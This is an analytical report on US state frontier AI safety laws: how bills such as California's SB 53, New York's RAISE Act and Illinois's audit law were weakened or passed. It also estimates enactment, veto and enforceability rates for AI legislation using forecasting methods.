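*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state frontier AI bills through June 2026. Much of the table below comes from that comparison. The table has separate columns for the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 and as it stands in force after the 2026 amendment.

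| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, yearly |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
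| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests models for dangerous abilities, which results it would consider too risky, and how it would respond. Developers may remove sensitive details before publishing it. California, Illinois and the amended New York law shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the penalty row, the second figure is for repeat violations.

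CSIS gives 15 days as the usual reporting deadline in Illinois, but Steptoe, Dougherty and a law firm's analysis, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), all give 72 hours for the signed law.

### California's veto and the lighter bill that followed

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these proposals. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some modified versions of those models. It would have imposed duties on auditors as well as developers, and required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, and that negotiators on the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

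Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after much of the industry objected. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned a group of experts to propose another approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection.

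Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and records a Senate vote of 37–0. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 did not address Newsom's objection that the bill he vetoed left out smaller models. It too applies only to models above 10^26 operations, and it places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier draft required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law has a state department review the thresholds every year from 2027, according to an October 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Legislators changed the weight of the duties rather than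 extending them to smaller models, so a governor's stated objection can be a poor guide to the version he will sign.

Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Instead of being audited, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Measuring dilution by comparing a bill's first and last texts misses cuts made before the bill was introduced. By that measure, SB 53 lost almost nothing, because its requirements were light from the start and remained so. Nearly all the cuts happened between the veto of SB 1047 and the introduction of SB 53.

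### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version they passed would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier draft included whistleblower protections, but legislators cut them.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with its sponsors over the following months, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She signed the original text in December on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe the resulting law as nearly identical to California's and call this the "Sacramento effect". Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according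 to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York's RAISE Act lost its release ban, and its maximum penalties fell by 90%. It also lost its audit requirement, after what *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Dougherty reports that the state kept a single audit for developers when they first grow large enough to qualify, but this appears to be a mistake. CSIS found only a disclosure duty in the final text, and *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* also reads it as requiring developers to describe how they use third parties, but not to use any.

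New York kept some of what set its bill apart, including the 72-hour deadline, and created an office to oversee developers' reports. The sponsor stresses in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that the agreed text offers protections beyond California's.

The first-passed and amended versions of New York's RAISE Act are easy to confuse. A JD Supra summary from the time of the signing is based on the text the legislature first passed. More than three months after the amendment, Levi and colleagues still gave the act's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 deaths or serious injuries, while CSIS says the final version lowered it to 50. A forecaster who scores the act from a December 2025 summary could record an audit requirement and a release ban that never took effect.

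### Illinois enacts the audit

The Illinois bill, SB 3312, got stronger as it moved through the legislature. The introduced version required a safety framework and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The final act kept these and added the yearly audit that California and New York had dropped. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay fees to cover the cost of running the system.

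OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most at stake, both supported SB 315, including its audit requirement, although several technology trade groups opposed the bill. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards, and other groups called the requirement premature because no certified auditors existed. OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that it was open to Illinois, California and New York aligning their rules as a substitute for a federal standard. The two companies' support probably helped the bill more than anything in its text, although we can't separate the effect of their endorsement from that of a friendly legislature and governor based on one case.

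The auditor determines only whether the developer has complied with the act and followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could carry out every step of its plan and still have a risky model.

Massachusetts may go further. S 2630 mostly copied California's text, but by July the Senate had added a much stronger version to a $575 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Outside evaluators would test the models themselves for catastrophic risks, in addition to a yearly compliance audit. The tests would take place at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). According to Steptoe's summary, developers would update their risk reports every 180 days, with an evaluation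 after each report. The results would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a model's development.

This time the two companies disagree. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, but OpenAI wants the state to follow Illinois instead. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts tests to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

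The House version of the economic development bill has no frontier provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the texts since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The whole bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January. Michigan's HB 4668, which resembles the original RAISE Act and includes an audit, also expires when its legislature's term ends. In June, CSIS found that it was far from approval. The record for the period will be 3 out of 15 (20%) if both bills fail, or 4 out of 15 (27%) if only the Massachusetts bill succeeds.

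### Measuring the dilution

SB 1047 had all seven provisions in the table. SB 53 kept the published framework and whistleblower protection at full strength, weakened incident reporting and penalties, and dropped the other three. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had five of the seven. The amended act kept two of those at full strength, weakened the penalties and dropped the other two.

| Change | Provisions at the start | Kept in full | Weakened | Dropped |
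|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| RAISE, June 2025 to 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Giving every provision equal weight is misleading because the dropped provisions were the ones that could have stopped a developer from doing something or let an outsider check its work. Most of what survived involves writing documents and sending reports.

For a forecast, what matters is the second factor in the formula, the chance that a bill's main duty survives if the bill is enacted. It depends heavily on which duty the question is about:

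- Publishing a safety framework survived in all three frontier laws. Laplace's rule gives 80%, with an interval from 40% to 99%.
- A third-party audit was in all three proposals at some point and survived in one. The estimate is 40%, with an interval from 7% to 81%.
- A ban on releasing dangerous models was in one of the three, the RAISE Act, and did not survive. One case is too few for a useful rate.

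If the 27% estimate for enactment is right, a new proposal has about a 21% chance of creating a duty to publish a framework. For bills that include an audit at some stage, the chance of creating an audit duty is about 11%.

### Connecticut and Texas

Connecticut's SB 5 is the hardest case to score. It became law in 2026 as a broad act covering AI companions, automated employment decisions and several other subjects. Duball and White call it a compromise after three years of debate in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto a separate framework that nearly passed in 2024.

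The frontier section of SB 5 requires developers to let employees report risks anonymously and to keep company leaders informed about how those reports are being handled. It does not require a published safety framework. A tracker could reasonably list SB 5 as a frontier law, since it places a real duty on frontier developers. But someone asking about binding safety rules probably means something more, so the main count treats it as a failure. If it counted as a fourth frontier law, the published framework requirement would have survived in three out of four, and the estimate for that requirement would fall from 80% to 67%.

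Texas's HB 149, which is not a frontier safety bill, was cut in similar ways. It drew attention as a sweeping attempt to regulate AI across the private sector, but by the time it passed in 2025, many of its duties applied only to government bodies. MultiState notes, though, that it kept some broad transparency rules for companies that use AI. Of the twelve categories of duty in the IAPP's chart, two are marked for the final act and eight for Colorado's original AI Act, also a broad law.

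Cuts like those in the frontier bills don't seem to be unique to that subject. Texas reached the same result by instead keeping duties but changing who had to obey them, which a search for deleted sections would miss.

### Do lighter bills pass more often?

CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while moderate ones that resemble what the industry already does became law. It also suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards a disclosure model after California had settled on it. The history of the RAISE Act fits this pattern well.

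The comparison of the six state bills that CSIS examined is weak evidence about which bills pass, because only SB 1047 had failed by June 2026. Three others had passed or become law, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were pending. The changes in the bills' provisions are better evidence. Later bills omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and the RAISE Act lost its release ban.

The IAPP's chart allows a rough test with more bills. It shows how many of the twelve categories of duty each one covered in March 2026. Eight of the frontier proposals on the chart were undecided then and have since been settled:

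| Categories of duty in March 2026 | Proposals | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Illinois SB 3312 and Connecticut SB 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Four or five | Illinois HB 3506 and SB 3261, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont | 0 of 6 |

If the number of categories made no difference, the two bills that passed would be the two covering the fewest categories about 4% of the time. That supports CSIS, but other differences could explain the pattern. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also required plans to protect children, and those states differ politically from Illinois and Connecticut. Connecticut's bill was mostly about other things. The Illinois act was also no longer light when it passed, because the audit and the disclosure statement would probably put it in five categories.

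Light requirements aren't enough to get a bill passed. Illinois's SB 3444 offered developers protection from liability and still failed. A heavy provision doesn't always stop a bill either, as the Illinois audit requirement shows. Support from the largest developers fits the Illinois result better than the number of duties does. Massachusetts will test this further, because those developers are divided there.

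### Whether the laws bind developers

One view is that these laws change little. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025, before any of them became law, that leading companies already published some of the required information in their own safety policies. Brookings makes a similar point about SB 53, much of which writes into law practices that major companies say they follow. The developer writes its own framework and sets its own limits. None of the three laws lets a state stop a release. CSIS observes that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, no authority could have forced it to do so.

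The penalties are also small. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the main duties. It is uncertain which companies are covered. Public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, but Duball and White also list Anthropic among the companies covered by the Illinois act.

The opposing view is that writing a practice into law lets the state act when a company abandons it. A developer could drop a voluntary policy the day before a release without breaking any rule. Under these laws, it must follow the framework it publishes, explain major changes, and report serious incidents, or the attorney general can sue. Brookings, which recognises both sides, argues that the definition of catastrophic risk gives regulators and courts a standard they can apply. The laws also require a safety policy from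 rivals that never had one, which matters more for the least careful developers than for the most careful.

Both views are right, but about different duties. The laws count as successes in a forecast of "binding safety rules" because they create obligations that an authority can enforce, but they would count as failures in a forecast of whether a state can keep a dangerous model off the market.

Supporters of the second view also expect later laws to build on the first ones. Of the three attempts decided so far, one succeeded, when Illinois added an audit to California's model. The other two were New York bills that failed within months of the amended RAISE Act. S 10373 would have required yearly checks by accredited verifiers, and S 10456 would have let a state office set minimum standards for frameworks, ending developers' freedom to write their own. Massachusetts is due to decide the fourth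 attempt by 5 January.

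## Adjusting for stage, sponsor and calendar

The Massachusetts frontier proposal has already passed the state Senate, so the 1.8% rate at which Massachusetts bills become law is no longer a sensible estimate of its chances. A starting rate applies to a bill on the day a legislator introduces it. After that, the estimate should rise when the bill clears a stage and fall while it makes no progress.

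### What clearing a stage is worth

A bill can't become law under its own number without clearing every required stage, so the update takes one division:

P(enacted | cleared the stage) = P(enacted) ÷ P(cleared the stage)

Clearing a stage raises a bill's chances most where few bills clear it. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, studied about a million state bills. They counted a bill as reaching the floor if its first chamber passed it or held a recorded vote on it. On average, 41% of a state's bills reached the floor, but the share was about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas and under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts. Reaching the floor therefore multiplies a bill's chances of becoming law by about 1.3 in Colorado and by at least 6.7 in Massachusetts.

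The share of those bills that then become law is less certain. Eidelman and colleagues found that over 30% of state bills are enacted on average, which implies that roughly three quarters of bills that reach the floor become law. LexisNexis' *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills* gives an average of about 20%, which implies that about half do.

The Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 data give a rough record of AI bills by stage. Besides the 20 bills that passed both chambers, Gluck and colleagues report others that passed at least one chamber, with six, five and nine in three overlapping categories. Because of the overlap, there could be anywhere from 9 to 20 of these other bills. The table also counts Virginia's HB 2094, which passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it.

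| Private-sector AI bills, 2025 | Bills | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 210 | |
| Passed at least one chamber | 29 to 40 | 14% to 19% |
| Passed both chambers | 21 | 53% to 72% |
| Became law | 17 or 18 | 81% to 86% |

A private-sector AI bill that had passed one chamber had about an even chance of becoming law, compared with 8% for one just introduced. The chance may have been slightly higher, because some bills that had passed only one chamber could carry over into 2026.

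### The same stages in Congress

In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) followed bills through the three Congresses that began in 2017, 2019 and 2021. They also searched for bills whose text became law inside a larger act, such as a defense or budget act. The rates below are averages over the three Congresses.

| Stage reached | Became law on its own | On its own or inside another act |
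|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, past committee | 25% | 36% |
| House bill, passed the House | 28% | 37% |
| Senate bill, passed the Senate | 55% | No figure |
| House bill, past a Senate committee | 88% | No figure |
| House bill, passed both chambers | 98% | No figure |

The last three rows leave out bills absorbed into other acts, since some of those never cleared the stage themselves.

Only 1% to 2% of federal bills become law, but passing the House greatly raises a bill's chances. More than half of the bills that arrived from the House died in Senate committees without a hearing, while very few died later on the Senate floor. Action in a Senate committee is therefore the most important development to watch for after an AI bill passes the House.

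Party control matters more for bills that go from the Senate to the House. When one party held both chambers, 55% and 64% of Senate-passed bills became law on their own, compared with 46% when control was split. The DEFIANCE Act failed in the House in 2024, when control was split.

These rates cover all bills, and a large share of those that pass one chamber are minor and uncontroversial. A House-passed bill that puts duties on AI companies therefore probably has less than a 28% chance of becoming law on its own. It might still become law as part of a larger act. The number of Senate bills that did so after getting past committee rose from 36 in the first of the three Congresses to 102 in the third.

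### One bill, from introduction to signature

A hypothetical state bill would make chatbot companies pay for yearly safety audits. It is introduced in January, in a state with a typical record and a session that ends in late June.

| Date | What happens | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|
| January | A legislator introduces the bill | 8% |
| March | A committee approves it | 38% |
| April | The first chamber passes it | 50% |
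| Early June | It is still in the second chamber's committee | 17% |
| Mid-June | The second chamber passes it | 83% |
| July | The governor signs it | 100% |

Most of these figures come from the 2025 record above, using 35 as the number of bills that passed one chamber and 17.5, the midpoint of 17 and 18, as the number of laws. That record has no figures for the committee stage, so the March figure needs one more assumption. Volden and Wiseman found that about a quarter of House bills that got past committee did not pass the House. If state bills do about as well, the March estimate is 0.75 × 50%, or 38%.

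The fall in June comes from the calendar. Let *p* be the chance of enactment when the bill arrived at its current stage, and *F* the share of successful bills that have normally moved on by this date. Then:

P(enacted | still waiting) = p × (1 − F) ÷ (1 − p × F)

If 80% of the bills that the second chamber eventually passes have left committee by early June, the estimate for a bill still in committee then is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. The estimate is low because most bills that were going to pass would have left committee by then, even though nothing has gone wrong with this one.

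*F* has to be estimated from the legislature's own past sessions, because legislatures don't enact laws at a steady pace. By late March 2024, the 118th Congress had used 62% of its two years but had enacted only 15% of its eventual laws. For a House-passed bill with a 37% chance of becoming law, using the share of laws lowers the estimate to 33%, while using the share of time would lower it to 18%. The second estimate is much too low for a legislature that enacts so many of its laws late in the session.

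### What the sponsor, committee and text add

A forecaster could replace these hand calculations with a statistical model. Eidelman and colleagues built separate models for each state and chamber to predict whether a bill would reach the floor, which is easier than predicting whether it would become law. They worked for FiscalNote, the tracking-software company, so they had a commercial interest in the answer.

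| Information given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always guessing the state's more common outcome | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committees and basic facts about the bill | 81% |
| All of the above | 86% |
| All of the above, plus votes and other events after introduction | 94% |

Knowing who sponsored a bill improved predictions slightly more than knowing what it was about, and knowing its committee improved them more than either. The committee information included whether the sponsors sat on the committee that received the bill, which was one of the more consistently useful facts across states. The sponsor's party mattered a lot in some legislatures and hardly at all in others. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority was the most useful fact about sponsorship in Wisconsin but ranked near the bottom in Texas, where parties are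 weaker. Having sponsors from both parties was a strong signal in Virginia and Missouri but a negligible one in Minnesota and Pennsylvania.

A minority-party sponsor should therefore lower an estimate much more in Wisconsin than in Texas. The study gives no simple multiplier, but a forecaster can instead count how often that party's bills have passed in the same chamber.

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) addresses the harder question of enactment, using 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015. Only 2,513 became law, so always guessing "not enacted" would have been right 96% of the time without identifying any of the bills that became law.

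High accuracy is easy to get when most bills fail, and a worse forecaster can even score higher than a better one. If 40 of 1,000 bills become law, a forecaster who predicts failure every time is 96% accurate. A second forecaster picks 80 likely winners, of which 30 become law, so 50 predictions of success are wrong and 10 laws are missed. The second forecaster is only 94% accurate but is much more useful to anyone preparing for new laws.

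The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bill became law and 0 if it failed, so lower scores are better. Nay also reports how often a model would rank a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score | Ranked correctly |
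|---|---|---|
| The chamber's past enactment rate | 0.035 | 58% |
| Text at introduction | 0.035 | 76% |
| Sponsor, committee and other context at introduction | 0.031 | 83% |
| Text and context at introduction | 0.029 | 85% |
| Latest text and context | 0.021 | 96% |

At introduction, the full model improved on the base rate by about 17%. Text alone did no better than the base rate on the Brier score but was still useful for ranking bills. A sponsor in the majority party considerably raised a bill's predicted chances, as did a sponsor's years in Congress.

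With the latest text, the improvement grew to 40%, but much of that probably reflects the bill's stage. The text of 87% of bills never changed after introduction because those bills did not advance, so a revised text is a sign of progress. The majority-party signal was also weaker in this version. If a forecaster has already raised an estimate because a bill left committee, adding the full adjustment for a powerful sponsor would count some of the sponsor's influence twice, since the sponsor is partly why the bill left.

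Forecasts can also mislead for vehicle bills, whose original text is replaced with an unrelated proposal. The Affordable Care Act passed in a bill that began as a short measure on housing taxes for service members. The model's estimated chance of enactment was 23% based on the original text and 60% based on the final text, but the first estimate was for the housing tax measure.

Nay trained each model only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to. Eidelman and colleagues trained on nine tenths of their bills and tested on the rest, so a model could learn from bills in the same session as those it was predicting, which makes their accuracy figures a little too high. Both models are old, and newer language models could probably extract more information from a bill's text. The ranking of clues (stage first, then committee and sponsor, then subject) is likely to hold up better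 than the exact scores.

### How AI bills die

Most AI bills that fail are never voted down. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 bills and laws on AI content transparency (ways to label, track or detect AI-generated material).

| Source | Documents | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 32 | 6 |
| US Congress | 10 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The only EU document is the AI Act. Of the 36 bills that failed, most lapsed when a legislative period ended, though the researchers don't give an exact number. One, Louisiana's S 97, passed the legislature but the governor vetoed it, citing free speech and the need for more study of generative AI.

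The state rate of 19% is close to MultiState's 16% for all state AI bills in 2024, but the sample is small and was not designed to measure how often bills pass. The researchers searched a few trackers and official sites for words such as "watermark" and "deepfakes", covering January 2022 to 3 January 2025, and their state sources relied heavily on lists from 2024. The bills also range from disclosure rules for election advertisements to duties on companies that provide AI models, so 19% is a poor starting estimate for any one type. The finding that most failures were lapses is more reliable because it matches what happens to bills in general.

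A lapse is weaker evidence against a proposal than a lost vote is. A committee chair may have disliked a bill that lapsed, but it may also have arrived late, or waited behind a budget. A lost vote shows that a majority opposed the bill, at least in that form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all proposals have majority support and that their fates divide like this:

| Outcome | Majority supports it | Majority doesn't |
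|---|---|---|
| Becomes law | 39% | 5% |
| Lapses | 60% | 85% |
| Loses a vote | 1% | 10% |

The chance that a proposal has majority support falls from 50% to 41% (60 ÷ 145) after a lapse, compared with 9% (1 ÷ 11) after a lost vote. The exact figures don't matter much. A lapse is weak evidence about support because nearly all proposals lapse, with or without it.

However, if a bill had a hearing, plenty of time and a friendly chair but never got a vote, its sponsor may have found too little support to pass it. Similarly, the slow progress of Canada's AI bill was a stronger sign of poor prospects than the prorogation that ended it.

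Some lapsed bills have also become law through another bill. In the last Congress that Volden and Wiseman studied, 55% of the Senate bills that got past committee never went to the House on their own, but a third of those became law as part of other legislation.

How often failed proposals return is harder to estimate. Volden and Wiseman report that many House-passed bills that died on the Senate floor became law in later Congresses, but they give no percentage. To calculate a rate for AI proposals, someone would have to group bills by proposal across several sessions, as with the Illinois safety act. Until someone does, a sponsor's promise to try again is better evidence that a proposal will return than any general rate.

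### Vetoes

Governors veto few of the bills that reach them. MultiState found that state legislators had considered 191,600 bills in the 2025–2026 sessions and sent fewer than 19,000 to governors, who vetoed 4.4% of them. About a fifth of states were still in session, so these figures may change.

Four of the 11 states with divided government (36%) are among the ten states with the highest veto rates, compared with six of the roughly 39 states under one-party control (15%). MultiState cites those six as evidence that governors veto more when their own party controls both chambers, but this doesn't account for how many more one-party states there are.

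The state rates also appear to be vetoes divided by bills introduced. California's rate is 3.3%, though its governor vetoed 13.4% of the bills he received in 2025. This method raises the rates of states that pass a large share of their bills, such as Colorado, which has the highest rate at 8%.

Vetoes can be a serious obstacle under divided government. Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, vetoed 32% of the bills from a Republican legislature in one year, compared with 3.7% for the average governor, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Evers Vetoes GOP Bills at Record Rate*. At those rates, the invented chatbot bill would have a 68% chance of avoiding a veto after passing both chambers, compared with 96% under an average governor.

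Legislatures seldom override vetoes. Only nine states did so in the 2025–2026 sessions, by MultiState's count, and success depended on how many votes an override needed and how many the majority party had. In Kentucky, where a simple majority is enough, Republicans overrode nearly all of a Democratic governor's vetoes. In Kansas, a Republican supermajority overrode about two thirds. California's legislature last overrode a governor in 1979, according to CalMatters (2024), even though nearly all of the 189 bills vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two thirds in favour.

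### Governors and AI bills

California needs a separate veto rate because it passes so many AI bills. Gavin Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 through 2025, or 14%, based on the yearly figures in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025). His annual rate ranged from 8% in 2021 to 17% in 2019.

In 2026, his last year in office, Gov. Gavin Newsom signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120, a veto rate of 10.3%. Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) gives those totals for his "term", but they add up to the 1,160 bills that CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) gives for the year.

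AI bills that bind companies seem to face more vetoes than that. Of the 21 private-sector AI bills that passed both chambers in 2025, governors vetoed three or four, or 14% to 19%. They include:

- Virginia's HB 2094, on high-risk AI systems, which would also have given the attorney general more power to investigate
- California's AB 1064, on chatbots for children
- California's SB 7, on employers' use of automated decisions

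Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that California's unions backed in 2026 and vetoed the other two, which dealt with health care workers (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). With the other bills counted, the total is five or six vetoes out of 30 bills, or 17% to 20%. Most were in California, where vetoes are common, and the union bills were a prominent set rather than a random one. A fair adjustment is to start from the governor's own veto rate and raise it by perhaps half for a bill that industry is fighting.

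A governor's circumstances matter as well. The unions had told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, which Johnson describes as expected. Virginia's legislature and governorship are now both under Democratic control, so a bill like HB 2094 would probably have better odds there than in 2025. And Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his record will soon be of little use. Over 42 years, California's veto rate has averaged 17.4%, but it has ranged from about 1% under Jerry Brown to 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger, according to Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*

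### After a veto

A vetoed bill has already passed a legislature, unlike most failed bills, and its sponsor knows who has to be persuaded. After Newsom vetoed SB 7, legislators passed a different version in 2026 as SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Newsom signed it on 30 September, less than a year after the veto. The SB 1047 veto also led to a narrower law a year later.

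Passing a vetoed bill again doesn't guarantee a signature, though. In 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills that he had vetoed before (Stocktonia, 2025). The count leaves out previously vetoed bills that he signed, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored AB 1064, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it. After the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025, the group promised to strengthen it and bring it back in 2026 (Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*). It also prepared a ballot initiative, which would go directly to voters and not need the governor's signature.

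OpenAI prepared a rival initiative. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while the other would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both, whichever initiative got more votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use technology to identify children, submit to independent safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or encouraging emotional dependence. The attorney general would enforce the act.

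An initiative avoids a veto but can be hard to amend. A critic told LAist that any amendment would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, so a weak measure could block stronger rules later. That might explain why a company would support one.

It is unclear whether the initiative qualified for the November 2026 ballot. An undated LAist article described it as still gathering signatures. A forecaster building a base rate for AI ballot measures should leave its outcome blank, rather than count it as a defeat, until California's election records show what happened.

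Some of what the initiative asked for became law anyway. According to Tobey and colleagues, Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children, verify users' ages and undergo independent child safety audits. The threat of a ballot measure may have encouraged legislators to act, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. A forecaster who tracked AB 1064 only by its number would have missed the new law.

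## From signature to enforcement: delay, repeal, lawsuits and preemption

Illinois enacted its frontier law in July 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. New York's frontier law and Colorado's law on automated decisions take effect the same day, so none of the three was in force on 5 December 2026. Trackers such as the IAPP's do not follow laws after signature, so finding out which AI laws an authority could enforce today means checking each one.

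### A checklist for enforceability

A duty is enforceable on a given date if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Has the duty started?
2. Can a particular agency, attorney general or private claimant enforce it?
3. Does breaking it carry a penalty or give someone a remedy?
4. Has the agency issued any rules that the duty depends on?
5. Is the law free of court orders against enforcing it?

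The table applies the checklist to seven of the main state laws that place duties on AI companies.

| Law | Duties start | Enforcer | Penalty | Missing rules or court challenges | Enforceable on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None known | Yes |
| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | Civil penalties | None known | Yes |
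| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | None named | None of its own | Lawsuit by xAI | Arguably |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Never | Attorney general | Civil penalties | Repealed | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Civil penalties | Proposed rules in dispute in October, lawsuit by xAI | Not yet |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None known | Not yet |
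| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None known | Not yet |

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It is the hardest to score because California would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices.

Two or three of the seven laws were therefore enforceable in early December. If nothing changes, five or six will be four weeks later.

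Narrower laws probably become enforceable more often. State laws take effect within a few months by default, so most of the 28 private-sector mandates that MultiState counted for 2025 should be in effect by now. California is a partial exception because its recent AI laws take effect on dates from January 2026 through 2028, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

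Only four of the seven broad laws have reached their original start date, and three of those started on time. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that a broad law starts on time, with an interval from 28% to 95%. Counting the EU's postponed high-risk duties would make the record three out of five.

### Colorado's AI Act after signature

The law that missed its date was Colorado's SB 24-205, the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI systems.

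| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the act, which is due to start on 1 February 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | SB 25-318, a bill to amend the act, fails |
| August 2025 | A special session passes SB 25B-004, which moves the start to 30 June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes a work group on AI policy |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order that singles out the act |
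| 17 March 2026 | The work group publishes a draft replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sues to block the act |
| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department moves to join the lawsuit |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court order halts enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the act |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement is due to start |

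The act lasted three days short of two years and never bound a company. A tracker would record three enacted AI laws over that time (the act, the delay and the replacement), yet on 5 December 2026 no company had a duty under any of them. CAID lists the delay, SB 25B-004, as a new transparency law, though its lasting effect was to postpone the act's effective date.

The replacement kept the less demanding duties. The law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty was the main point of the original act, so a forecaster who asked in 2024 whether it would ever be enforceable should score the answer as no.

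The work group's March draft would instead require a company to tell people before using an automated tool to help decide on something like a job or a loan, and to explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. People could correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the outcome. The company would have to keep records for three years, and would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

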